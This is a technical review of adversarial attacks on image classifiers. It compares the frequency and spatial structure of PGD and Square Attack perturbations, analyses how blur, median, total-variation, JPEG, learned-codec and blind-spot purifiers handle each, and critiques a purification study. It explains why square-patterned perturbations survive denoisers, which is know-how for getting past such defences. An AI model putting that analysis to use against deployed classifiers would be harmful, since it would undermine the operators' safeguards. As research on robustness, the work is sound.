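However, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) found in *Prior Convictions* that neighbouring gradient values tend to be similar. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the gradient in each square tile with the tile's average and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

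Both findings can hold at once. The square of that cosine is the share of the gradient's energy that survives the averaging. With tiles 10 pixels wide, static would have a cosine of about 0.1. A gradient with a cosine of 0.4 would be four times better aligned with its tile averages than static, which would greatly help an attacker who picks one sign per tile. But 84% of its energy would be variation within the tiles, so it would look like noise.

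### Perturbations are not always high-frequency

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that the perturbations' energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, as in static. Many papers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, but these were high-frequency only compared with photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. On an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum like that of natural images.

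*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis on larger datasets. For ordinary networks, the spectrum was weighted towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but towards low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. Shrinking the ImageNet pictures did not change the result, so picture size doesn't explain the difference.

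A more likely explanation is that the networks rely on different frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. An attack can do more damage by perturbing low frequencies if the network depends heavily on them.

Their spectra show the direction of the difference better than its size. They plotted the gradient with respect to the perturbation, arguing that it is proportional to the perturbation itself. This proportionality fails once PGD applies the sign function, which, as they note elsewhere, moves some low-frequency energy into high frequencies. They also used histogram equalisation, an image adjustment that makes faint differences easy to see.

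Other measurements also show that the high-frequency description is too simple. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) split images into frequency bands using wavelets, which are short, localised waves. Across four convolutional networks and three datasets, PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, changed the images most in the upper part of the low-frequency range. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that FGSM perturbations concentrate at the frequencies the network is sensitive to, which need not be high.

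Maiya and colleagues attribute the pattern to the dataset alone because they saw the same trends on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are both convolutional networks. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that low and middle frequencies accounted for most of the attack's effect, which was not the case for convolutional networks on the same images. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the network.

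PGD noise on ImageNet has energy at low and middle frequencies, so its neighbouring pixels are probably somewhat correlated, though far less than pixels within a tile.

### Telling Square Attack from PGD

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) averaged the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, separately for Square Attack and for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The pixel averages showed no obvious pattern because the changes fall in different places in each picture, but the averaged spectra showed clear and systematic patterns.

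They then trained simple detectors to recognise attacked pictures from their Fourier spectra. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector scored 94 for APGD and 64 for Square Attack. Square Attack may be harder to detect because blocks of flat colour have most of their energy at the same frequencies as photographs. But on ImageNet the gap shrank to 4 points (82 against 78), so that cannot be the full explanation.

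Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) give stronger evidence that each attack has its own texture in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify the attack and its budget from the perturbation alone. There were 17 possible answers: FGSM, L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and Square Attack at four budgets each, plus a patch attack, which can change one area of the picture by any amount. The network was right 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

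A defender never sees the perturbation by itself. The network identified the attack with only 55% accuracy from the attacked picture, but with 85% accuracy from the JPEG residual, which is the difference between the attacked picture and a JPEG-compressed copy of it. Most of the errors involved small budgets, and L2 PGD was harder to identify than the L-infinity attacks.

Nicholson and Emanuele also checked whether the network was telling the attacks apart by the wrong classes they produced. It probably was not, because PGD and Square Attack tended to push pictures into the same wrong classes. For example, pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, most often got the same wrong label under both. The network could tell the two attacks' perturbations apart almost perfectly, but its accuracy does not reveal which property it used, so smoothness may be only part of the difference.

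### Two hard cases

When the stripes strictly alternate between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ instead of varying randomly, the mean of every 4-by-4 patch is exactly zero, the average step is $1.00\epsilon$, as in static, and only 0.1% of the energy lies in the low-frequency region. By those three measures the pattern is at least as noisy as static. But one pixel determines all the others, because the correlation is −1 between horizontal neighbours and 1 between vertical neighbours. About 81% of the energy is in a single coefficient.

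A perturbation is structured if it follows a predictable pattern. Alternating stripes are therefore both structured and high-frequency. A blur would remove them, because neighbouring columns cancel. Against a purifier that averages neighbouring pixels, a narrower kind of structure matters, in which the mean over a patch stays away from zero.

Gradient noise is a hard case for the opposite reason. It depends entirely on the picture and the network, so someone with both could predict every value. Gradients tend to be larger where the picture matters to the decision, which is how saliency maps highlight the relevant object. L-infinity PGD discards these differences in size, but L2 PGD keeps them, so an L2 perturbation may be strong on a dog and weak on the sky behind it. Neighbouring pixels then help predict the size of a pixel's change but not its sign. The patch means can still be close to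 zero, and such noise has little structure under the definition used here.

### The constraint makes the structure

Square Attack sees only scores while PGD uses gradients, but this alone does not explain why their perturbations differ in texture. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran a variant of Square Attack with scattered pixels, independent signs and a random-noise start. It too sees only scores, yet its perturbations should look much like static, apart from any slight pattern left by the choice of accepted changes.

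Gradient-based attacks can also be highly structured. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, took the DCT of the perturbation, set all but the lowest frequencies to zero, transformed it back, and computed the gradient through these steps. In one setting they kept 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or 18.3% of the coefficients. If the energy is spread evenly over those coefficients, the correlation between neighbouring pixels is about 0.72. With 32 frequencies, their tightest setting, it is about 0.98, higher than in the 20-pixel tiles.

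An attack can still succeed under such a constraint. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to either low or high frequencies when attacking models that answer questions about pictures, with success rates of 79% and 82%.

A constraint can also make perturbations smooth without explicitly limiting their frequency. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) builds its perturbations through an image generator's decoder, the part that turns a short code into a picture. The resulting perturbations are smooth and low-frequency, while attacks that change pixels directly also leave energy at higher frequencies.

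Some structured perturbations can be made without access to the network. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) found that convolutional networks were vulnerable to a single random pattern of tiles when the tiles were the right size. Yin and colleagues cut accuracy on ImageNet photographs to below 10% by adding one regular wave, but the wave had an L2 size of 24, almost five times the budget of 5 that Cha and colleagues used.

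Whether a constraint is worth having depends partly on what the attacker can see. In the earlier example, where the gradient alternates between 1.2 and −0.8, an attacker who knows every sign raises the loss by about $1.0\epsilon$ per pixel, while using one sign for the whole region raises it by only $0.2\epsilon$. An attacker with gradients would lose four-fifths of the gain by using uniform blocks, and so needs another reason to use them. *TESSER* and *Latent Transfer Attack* constrain their perturbations so that they also fool networks the attacker has not seen.

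A score-based attacker needs many queries to learn all those signs. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, using tiles 8 pixels wide reduces the number of unknown values from 150,528 to 2,352. The attacker loses the fine detail but needs far fewer queries to find the rest.

A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool a network. Ilyas and colleagues set a random fifth of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip, so about three in five were right. A single step in the resulting direction, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, fooled the network on more than 60% of photographs.

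They also tested their attack, Bandits, with and without tiles on Inception v3, allowing up to 10,000 queries. Tiles reduced the average number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 11.6% of photographs to 4.6%.

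## What each kind of denoiser assumes about noise

A denoiser receives only the attacked image, so it needs a rule for separating the perturbation from the original, and each rule depends on an assumption about noise.

The calculations below show how each purifier affects static and a uniform square. They follow from the definitions of the methods, and most assume a flat grey background.

### Gaussian blur

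A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights form a small grid $k$ and add up to 1. Averaging a sum gives the same result as summing the averages, so for a photograph $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$

$$G(x+\delta) = (x+\delta)*k = x*k + \delta*k = G(x) + G(\delta)$$

where $*$ stands for sliding the grid across the picture. The blur therefore acts on the photograph and the perturbation separately, and what happens to the perturbation does not depend on the photograph.

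Cha and colleagues used this to explain why blurring works. They had found that PGD noise has a symmetric distribution as well as near-zero patch means, so they assumed that $G(\delta)$ is close to zero. They then repeatedly blurred 1,000 photographs and their attacked copies. With each pass, the two blurred versions' distances from the original photograph became more similar, but both distances also grew.

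The argument needs neighbouring changes to be nearly independent, as well as symmetrically distributed with zero mean, because the blur gives central pixels more weight. The row of changes (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1) has a zero mean and a symmetric distribution, yet a 5-pixel blur turns its middle value from 0 into 0.38.

Their best setting was seven passes with a grid 5 pixels wide and a standard deviation of $(5-1)/6$, or 0.667 pixels. The weights in each direction are 0.007, 0.194, 0.598, 0.194 and 0.007. Seven passes act like one wider blur with a standard deviation of about 1.76 pixels. One pass reduces static to 43% of its typical size, and seven passes reduce it to 16%. These percentages are the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the full two-dimensional blur.

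Random one-pixel stripes keep 40% of their size after seven passes, because the blur averages only across them. Strictly alternating stripes keep 22% after one pass and almost nothing after seven.

A square 4 pixels wide, surrounded by unperturbed pixels, keeps 54% of its shift at the centre, while one 9 pixels wide keeps 98%. If the surrounding pixels have shifted the opposite way, the smaller square keeps only 7%, while the larger one still keeps 96%.

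### Median filters and total variation

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, often 3 by 3. It removes isolated specks, because a single outlier among nine values is never the median, and it preserves edges that a blur would soften. If an attack shifts the values in a large square, a pixel inside the square has a window full of shifted values, so it keeps the whole shift. The filter removes the shift only at the square's corners, where just four of the nine values in the window are shifted.

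A 3×3 median filter does little to reduce noise in which each pixel is independently shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. On a flat background, the median of nine such values is again $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so every pixel stays as far from its original value as before. Neighbouring windows share six of their nine pixels, which raises the correlation between neighbouring pixels from 0 to 0.48 and turns the noise into blotches.

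A PGD perturbation depends on its signs, and about 64% of pixels keep theirs after filtering. That may still be enough for an attack with a large budget, since Ilyas and colleagues fooled most photographs with only about 60% of the signs correct. Gaussian noise, whose values vary in size, shrinks to 41% under the same filter.

Total-variation denoising looks for a picture $z$ that stays close to the input $x'$ but has small differences between neighbouring pixels:

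$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here TV is the total variation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A region of $h$ by $h$ pixels has about $2h^2$ neighbouring pairs, and in static the average difference between neighbours is $\epsilon$, so the total variation is about $2h^2\epsilon$. A lone square of the same size differs from its surroundings only along its border of $4h$ pairs, so its total variation is $4h\epsilon$. The penalty on static is therefore about $h/2$ times the penalty on the square, or ten times when $h$ is 20.

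Removing either perturbation completely incurs the same penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\epsilon^2$. For static, this is smaller than the penalty for leaving it alone once $\lambda$ exceeds $\epsilon/4$. For the square, $\lambda$ must exceed $h\epsilon/8$, which is $2.5\epsilon$ for a square 20 pixels wide. Denoising that strong would also flatten most of the photograph's faint detail.

In between, the denoiser lowers the square without removing it. If the square keeps its outline and its height becomes $c$, the denoiser minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2(\epsilon-c)^2 + 4h\lambda c$, which gives $c = \epsilon - 4\lambda/h$. The last column of the table uses $\lambda = \epsilon/4$.

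| Width of a lone square | Seven blurs | One 3-by-3 median filter | Total-variation denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 pixels | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 pixels | 54% | 100% | 75% |
| 9 pixels | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| 20 pixels | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The figures show how much of the shift is left at the centre of the square. All three methods remove single pixels and preserve wide squares, but their results differ for squares 2 to 4 pixels wide, the size Square Attack uses at the end of a run.

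### JPEG

JPEG splits the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, takes the DCT of each block, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors less. In the standard's example table for brightness, which common software uses at quality 50, the steps run from 10 to 121, and the step for the constant term is 16.

Suppose an attacker raises every pixel in a block by 8 levels. The constant term is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, so it rises by $64 \times 8/8 = 64$. That is exactly four quantisation steps, so rounding preserves the increase and the block still comes out 8 levels brighter.

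Static of the same size spreads over all 64 coefficients, each with a typical size of 8. On a flat background, a coefficient disappears if it is smaller than half its step. At quality 50, 43 of the 64 steps are above 32, and fewer than one in twenty of the coefficients with those steps remain. Only 11 steps are small enough, at 16 or less, to keep a coefficient of 8.

At quality 90, the usual scaling rule divides the steps by about five, and the step for the constant term becomes 3. The uniform shift becomes 7.9 or 8.3 levels, depending on the rounding. But 46 of the 64 steps are now 16 or less, so much of the static survives too. This level of compression has nearly the same effect on both perturbations, which fits Cha and colleagues' finding that light compression gave almost no protection against PGD.

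Much heavier compression does affect static and uniform shifts differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used JPEG at quality 20 against PGD with a budget of 4/255. At that quality the smallest rounding step is 25, more than six times the typical size of a static coefficient, so almost no static survives on a flat background. A uniform shift of 4 levels changes the constant term by 32, and the step for that term is 40, so rounding increases the shift to 5 levels four times out of five and removes it otherwise. In the paper's test, PGD fooled the classifier on every picture without compression but on only 19.4% with it.

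The attack's squares rarely line up with JPEG's 8×8 blocks. A 4×4-pixel square that fills one quarter of a block spreads its energy over several low-frequency coefficients. At quality 50, the four largest survive, and the square keeps about 73% of its average shift.

JPEG separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at half the resolution. A square with different signs in different channels is mostly a colour shift, and averaging neighbouring colour values does not weaken it if the square is large. At quality 50, the JPEG standard's quantisation step for the constant colour term is 17, so most of the shift also survives.

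### Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart. A value of 120 rounds to 109, but if the attacker raises it to 128, it rounds to 146, so a change of 8 grows to about 36. A value of 100 rounds to 109 even if the attacker raises or lowers it by 8.

Averaged over all starting values, rounding removes a change of 8 levels 78% of the time and turns it into a jump of 36 levels the other 22%, so the average shift is still 8. Rounding acts on each pixel separately, so it treats static and squares alike. In a flat region, though, all pixels start from the same value, so a uniform square shifts either the whole region or none of it.

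*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tested both kinds of rounding against an attacker who queried the defended classifier and received only labels. The attack made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or reduction to 3 bits when its steps were independent noise, but it succeeded against both when the steps were smooth and low-frequency.

The JPEG result matches the sums. The bit-depth result needs another explanation, because rounding each value separately cannot favour smooth perturbations. Guo and colleagues suggest that harmful directions are more common among low-frequency perturbations, so a random low-frequency step is more likely to help the attack. A structured attack can therefore beat a purifier for reasons unrelated to how the purifier works.

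### Learned compression

A neural codec compresses images, as JPEG does, but uses trained networks. One network turns the picture into a short code, and another reconstructs the picture from that code. Codecs trained only to limit reconstruction error tend to produce smooth images. Others are also trained for realism, so that their outputs are hard to tell from real photographs. These codecs replace the detail the code left out with plausible detail, such as leaf texture.

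*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds as purifiers on ImageNet, using PGD attacks that took the codec into account. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack on each codec.

| Codec | Realism | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | High | 11.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
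| ELIC | Low | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| CRDR | Low | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR | High | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC | Low | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC | High | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

CRDR and MRIC have an adjustable realism setting, so they allow the cleanest comparison between levels of realism. More realism helped at every budget. The MRIC figures may be too high, because MRIC was tested against only one of the attacks.

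Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented detail obscures the adversarial noise. If so, it should help most against fine-grained perturbations. A codec can replace the texture of a leaf without anyone noticing, but it has to keep the average colour of a region roughly right, and a large square changes that average. The attacks in the table were all gradient-based, so they do not test this.

### Blind-spot networks

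Many learned denoisers train on pairs of noisy and clean images. Microscopists often have no clean images, and *Noise2Void* (Krull, Buchholz and Jug, 2018) showed how to train without them. It uses a blind-spot network, which predicts each pixel from its surroundings without receiving the pixel itself as input.

In training, Noise2Void cut a 64 by 64 pixel patch from a noisy image, picked 64 pixels in it and overwrote each with the value of a nearby pixel. The network then had to predict the original noisy values of those pixels. Without hiding these values, the network could have scored perfectly by copying its input.

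Write the noisy value at pixel $i$ as $x_i = s_i + n_i$, the signal plus the noise, and the surroundings as $C_i$. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid C_i] = \mathbb{E}[s_i \mid C_i] + \mathbb{E}[n_i \mid C_i]$$

If the noise has mean zero and is independent from pixel to pixel, the surrounding pixels contain no information about $n_i$, and the last term is zero. The best prediction of the noisy value is then also the best prediction of the clean one. If neighbouring noise values are correlated, the last term is not zero, and the network learns to reproduce the part of the noise that it can predict from the surrounding pixels.

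Krull and colleagues showed this by adding noise with a faint checkerboard pattern to a photograph. Their network removed the random part of the noise but left the checkerboard, which became easier to see. The same happened with real microscope images, where denoising revealed stripes caused by the imaging system.

In *Noise2Inpaint* (2020), several learned denoisers also failed to remove spatially correlated noise, as did BM3D, a classic method that finds similar patches and filters them together. *Transfer learning for self-supervised, blind-spot seismic denoising* (2022) cites evidence that even minor correlation in the training noise makes a network reproduce the noise.

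### Why a purifier trained on clean pictures has the same problem

NCIS, the purifier built by Cha and colleagues, uses a blind-spot network, but one trained on clean photographs. The network therefore never learns to reproduce noise, so the explanation above does not apply directly.

The blind spot serves a different purpose here, which is to stop the network from copying its input. An ordinary denoising network trained to reproduce clean photographs would learn to do that, and so would copy the perturbation too. A blind-spot network has to rebuild each pixel from its surroundings. Cha and colleagues expected it to give nearly the same output for a photograph and its attacked copy, because the perturbation is small and the attacker computed it without taking the purifier into account.

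That expectation is reasonable for static, because its values in the surrounding pixels largely cancel. But deep inside a square, every surrounding pixel has moved by the same amount. If a network predicts each pixel as the average of its four neighbours, and those neighbours have all moved from 120 to 128, it predicts 128. A real network is more complicated, but one that reconstructs a pale wall as pale and a slightly darker wall as slightly darker must also reproduce most of a uniform shift.

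On PGD noise, the network's output was closer to the original photograph than the best Gaussian blur's for up to four passes. It was less effective at restoring the classifier's original answers on attacked pictures, and its results became unstable after more passes. Cha and colleagues then modified it to predict small patches instead of single pixels, partly to save memory, and combined it with the blur.

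### Repairs for correlated noise

Image denoising researchers have tried to fix blind-spot networks by hiding more pixels. Structured Noise2Void, from *Removing Structured Noise With Self-Supervised Blind-Spot Networks* (2020), extends the blind spot into a mask whose shape matches the noise. For horizontal streaks, for example, it also hides pixels to the left and right. According to CAREamics' software guide *structN2V*, users can find the right shape by measuring how strongly the picture correlates with shifted copies of itself.

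The mask only works if the noise has a consistent pattern. Seismic noise changes too much for one fixed mask, so the seismic study trained its network on synthetic data first and then adapted it briefly to the real recordings. *Noise2Inpaint* instead builds a statistical model of the correlation into the training objective. It removed the correlated noise, but the test used noise generated for the experiment, with known statistics.

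Ordinary photographs have correlated noise too. Most camera sensors record one colour at each pixel, and software fills in the other two from nearby pixels, which spreads the noise. *AP-BSN* (Lee, Son and Lee, 2022) found that a blind-spot network trained on such photographs ends up almost copying its input.

*When AWGN-based Denoiser Meets Real Noises* (Zhou, Jiao and colleagues, 2019) uses pixel-shuffle downsampling to adapt denoisers trained on independent noise to correlated noise. With a stride of 2, the downsampling splits a picture into four smaller ones, each made of every second pixel in both directions. Neighbours in the small pictures were further apart in the original, so their noise is less correlated. The method denoises the small pictures and then interleaves them back into one.

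Researchers disagreed about how large the stride should be. Zhou and colleagues found that a stride of 2 was usually enough for their denoiser. *Unpaired Learning of Deep Image Denoising* (2020) used a stride of 4 and noted that the method works because camera noise is correlated only over a short range. Lee and colleagues could not train their blind-spot network with a stride of 2 and got the best results with 5.

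With a large stride, thin lines and fine textures break up into isolated dots in the small pictures, and the network removes them as noise. Lee and colleagues therefore used a stride of 2 when denoising, although they had trained with a stride of 5.

On a benchmark of smartphone photographs, their method scored 34.9 decibels, against 27.7 for Noise2Void. Because the scale is logarithmic, this gap means that their method's squared error was about one-fifth of Noise2Void's. A further processing step raised the score to 36.0. The best network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs reached 39.4.

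Later methods went back to hiding pixels at full resolution. *Spatially Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning for Real-World Image Denoising* (2023) hides a 9-by-9-pixel neighbourhood. Park, Oh and Cho (2026) noticed that the correlation in camera noise is diamond-shaped, and gave the blind spot in *TM-BSN* the same shape so that it hides no more than necessary. *TM-BSN* beat the best earlier methods by 0.05 decibels on the smartphone benchmark and 0.33 decibels on another.

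These repairs are too small for most of Square Attack's squares. To hide a square of side $h$ from every pixel inside it, the blind spot must be $2h-1$ pixels wide, so a 9-by-9 blind spot can hide squares up to 5 pixels wide. A stride of 5 reduces a 5-pixel square to single pixels, but a 20-pixel square is still 4 pixels wide in each small picture. In the 300-query example, Square Attack gets down to 4-pixel squares only in the last fifth of the run.

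A blind spot for 20-pixel squares would be 39 pixels wide and hide 1,521 pixels, enough to cover an animal's eye in many photographs. Camera noise also has similar statistics from one photograph to the next, but an attacker can change the size of the squares.

A slightly brighter square could be an attacker's work or a real part of the scene, such as a faint reflection on a wall. Even with a wider blind spot, the surrounding pixels alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

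### Denoisers trained on attacked pictures

Some purifiers learn from examples of attacks instead of making an explicit assumption about texture. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD, 2018) uses a network trained on photographs attacked with FGSM and an iterated version of it to estimate each perturbation and subtract it.

They did not train it to match the clean photograph pixel by pixel. Small errors left in the picture can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers, so the output may look clean and still get the wrong label. HGD's training objective instead compares the classifier's internal responses to the denoised picture and to the clean one:

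$$L = \|\,\phi(D(x')) - \phi(x)\,\|_1$$

Here $D$ is the denoiser, and $\phi$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. This focuses the denoiser on what matters for the label, but also makes it dependent on the classifiers used in training.

NRP, the neural representation purifier that Cha and colleagues compared with NCIS, came two years later. It is trained on attacks generated without labels or a particular task. Each attack changes a photograph so that a pretrained network's internal responses move as far as possible from its responses to the original. The purifier learns to undo the change, while a second network pushes its outputs to look like real photographs. Distorting general visual features should produce more varied examples than fooling one classifier, so a purifier trained on them should cope with more attacks.

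In both cases, the assumption about noise comes from the training set, which contained only gradient-based perturbations. These are typically fine-grained. The denoiser may learn to recognise that texture, but its objective doesn't train it to handle the uniform squares of Square Attack. The textures differ enough that Nicholson and Emanuele's network could tell PGD from Square Attack almost perfectly when given the perturbation alone.

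If a learned denoiser fails to remove squares because of its training set, adding squares to that set should help. A blur would be harder to adapt, because its weights cannot depend on the image content. But a denoiser trained on squares could still confuse a faint square with a faint object, and an attacker could switch to another shape.

### Measuring what purifiers do

Different purifiers alter different frequency bands. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) showed this by comparing the DCT coefficients of images before and after purification, in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Its method needed a mark that any purifier would disturb, so it spread the perturbation randomly and uniformly instead of relying on one band.

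Evidence about which frequency bands need purifying is easy to misread. *MANI-Pure* found that the spectra of attacked and clean images matched at low and middle frequencies but diverged at high ones. Even a perturbation with a flat spectrum, like those Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, would produce this result, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies.

Wang and colleagues mapped how eight purifiers respond to noise at each pixel. They purified a picture, then added static of 16/255 and purified it again. They did this with five different patterns of static, averaging ten runs each time for purifiers that involve chance. Each colour value then received one of three labels:

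- **Purified:** the output never moved by more than 2/255.
- **Smoothed:** the output always moved in the same direction, although the static had gone both ways.
- **Sensitive:** the output still depended on the static.

They found few purified values and many smoothed ones, and concluded that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often push the attacked picture in a consistent direction. The sensitive regions also overlapped across purifiers. On clean pictures, the mean filter, the Gaussian filter and JPEG changed the input little, while purifiers based on diffusion models changed it more.

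The label "sensitive" covers a wide range of outcomes. A mean filter 5 pixels wide reduces static of 16/255 by four-fifths, to a typical size of 3.2/255. Yet on a flat background, about 94% of the values would still count as sensitive, because at least one of the five patterns would move them by more than 2/255.

Every probe used static, so the maps also show little about how the purifiers handle squares. The same mean filter would pass a large square of 16/255 at full strength, which is five times the typical amplitude of the static that remains after filtering. Repeating the experiment with uniform squares of several widths would show directly how much each purifier relies on noise being independent across pixels.

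## The experiment behind the claim

The argument from structure rests largely on the 2021 study by Cha and colleagues, who published a revised version in 2024.

### Measuring PGD noise

Cha and colleagues picked 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet training set and attacked each with ten steps of PGD at five budgets (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255). They subtracted the originals to get 5,000 perturbations, cut 100 random patches from each, and computed the mean and skewness of all 500,000 patches. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is, and it is zero when the values are symmetric around their mean. Both measures stayed close to zero. Targeted PGD, L2 PGD and CW, another gradient-based attack, gave similar results.

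The mean of the noise in a patch is more useful as a share of the perturbation budget than as a raw value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 16/255 keeps every patch mean within 0.063 of zero, so the raw means look "close to zero" whatever the pattern. Expressing them as a share of the budget distinguishes static-like noise from square-patterned noise.

### The purifiers and their gains against PGD

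The measurements led to the repeated blur. NCIS adds a blind-spot network $F$ to a wider blur $G$, whose grid is 11 pixels across instead of 5:

$$\text{NCIS}(x) = G(x) + F(x)$$

Cha and colleagues trained $F$ on clean photographs to supply $x - G(x)$, the detail that the blur $G$ removes. They apply NCIS and the blur seven times each. A uniform shift that passes through $G$ reaches the output unless $F$ subtracts it, and $F$ was not trained to do that.

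Against PGD, the 11-pixel blur alone reached a robust accuracy of 19.98%, the network alone 46.07%, and the two combined 48.06%, so the network provided most of the robustness.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-152 behind each defence. All the attacks are purifier-blind. The L-infinity budgets are 16/255 for PGD and 8/255 for Square Attack, and the L2 budget is 5 for both. The super-resolution defence uses a network trained to sharpen images. The NRP results are for its lightweight version.

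| Defence | No attack | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 | Square, L-infinity | Square, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.25 | 6.20 | 10.66 | 38.00 | 37.68 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 78.13 | 6.25 | 29.01 | 58.81 | 63.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 76.66 | 6.22 | 41.08 | 62.57 | 63.68 |
| Total variation | 69.84 | 17.41 | 59.15 | 51.23 | 58.05 |
| Super-resolution | 77.24 | 6.22 | 31.06 | 58.99 | 60.04 |
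| NRP | 72.24 | 9.60 | 55.84 | 53.10 | 59.25 |
| Repeated blur | 63.32 | 44.92 | 60.65 | 55.31 | 51.57 |
| NCIS | 68.93 | 48.06 | 64.28 | 58.52 | 55.95 |

The blur and NCIS performed far better than everything else tested against L-infinity PGD. The gains were similar on WideResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, where NCIS reached 49.26% and 51.46% respectively.

Cha and colleagues also tested the purifiers on four commercial image services, using perturbations computed on substitute networks. For each service they kept 100 pictures whose top five labels had all changed. NCIS recovered 21% to 28% of the original labels on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services and 62% on Clarifai. JPEG recovered 8% to 12% on the first three services and 58% on Clarifai.

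### The Square Attack result

For Square Attack, Cha and colleagues allowed 300 queries and set the starting share $p$ to 0.1. They acknowledged that the attack needs more queries to be fully effective, but it still made the undefended network misclassify about half of the pictures it had originally classified correctly.

The result that prompted the explanation is clear only in the L2 column, where the blur and NCIS have the lowest accuracy of any defence. In the L-infinity column, NCIS is within half a point of JPEG and super-resolution, four points below bit-depth reduction, and seven points above total-variation denoising.

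They believed the cause was the structured noise visible in their plots. This noise had a mean of almost zero over a whole image, and neither NRP nor their own purifiers take it into account. The 2021 paper lists this as a limitation of NCIS, along with its slow speed. NCIS takes 0.078 seconds per image, compared with 0.007 for JPEG. Cha, Ko and colleagues (2024) repeat the figures and the explanation in *Supplementary Materials for NCIS*, but the revised paper drops the limitations section.

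The whole-image mean cannot be used to test this explanation because squares of opposite sign cancel out. The patch mean could be used, but it was reported only for gradient-based attacks.

The squares in this test may also have been small. The study took its default settings from Torchattacks, a library of attack code whose schedule halves $p$ one more time than the original, at step 500 of 10,000. With 300 queries, this schedule makes the squares at most 6 pixels wide from query 121 onwards and 3 pixels wide by the end. Seven passes of the blur reduce the shift of a lone 3-pixel square to a little over a third of its original value. The blur should therefore have weakened the late squares considerably but barely changed the large, early ones.

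### Accuracy lost before the attack

With the blur, the classifier mislabels many unattacked pictures, and its clean accuracy is only 63.32%. Even if the blur had removed every square, it could barely have matched the 62.57% that bit-depth reduction kept under attack. Ranking the defences by how much accuracy each loses under attack, relative to its clean accuracy, gives a very different order. The AutoAttack column comes from another purifier-blind test, which the 2024 supplement added.

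| Defence | Points lost to Square, L-infinity 8/255 | Points lost to Square, L2 | Points lost to AutoAttack, L-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 40.6 | 78.3 |
| JPEG | 19.3 | 14.9 | 76.5 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 14.1 | 13.0 | 74.6 |
| Total variation | 18.6 | 11.8 | not tested |
| Super-resolution | 18.3 | 17.2 | 75.2 |
| NRP | 19.1 | 13.0 | 48.2 |
| Repeated blur | 8.0 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
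| NCIS | 10.4 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

In the L-infinity test, the blur and NCIS now come first and second. In the L2 test, their losses are about average.

The subtraction assumes that the clean and attacked figures come from the same pictures. Cha and colleagues say that their experiments use the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 pictures, but they don't say how many they used in the Square Attack test. In at least one other test they used a random tenth of the set, or 5,000 pictures. They seem not to have done so here, because any accuracy measured on 5,000 pictures is a multiple of 0.02%, as all twelve figures in the random-tenth test are, and JPEG's 58.81% is not.

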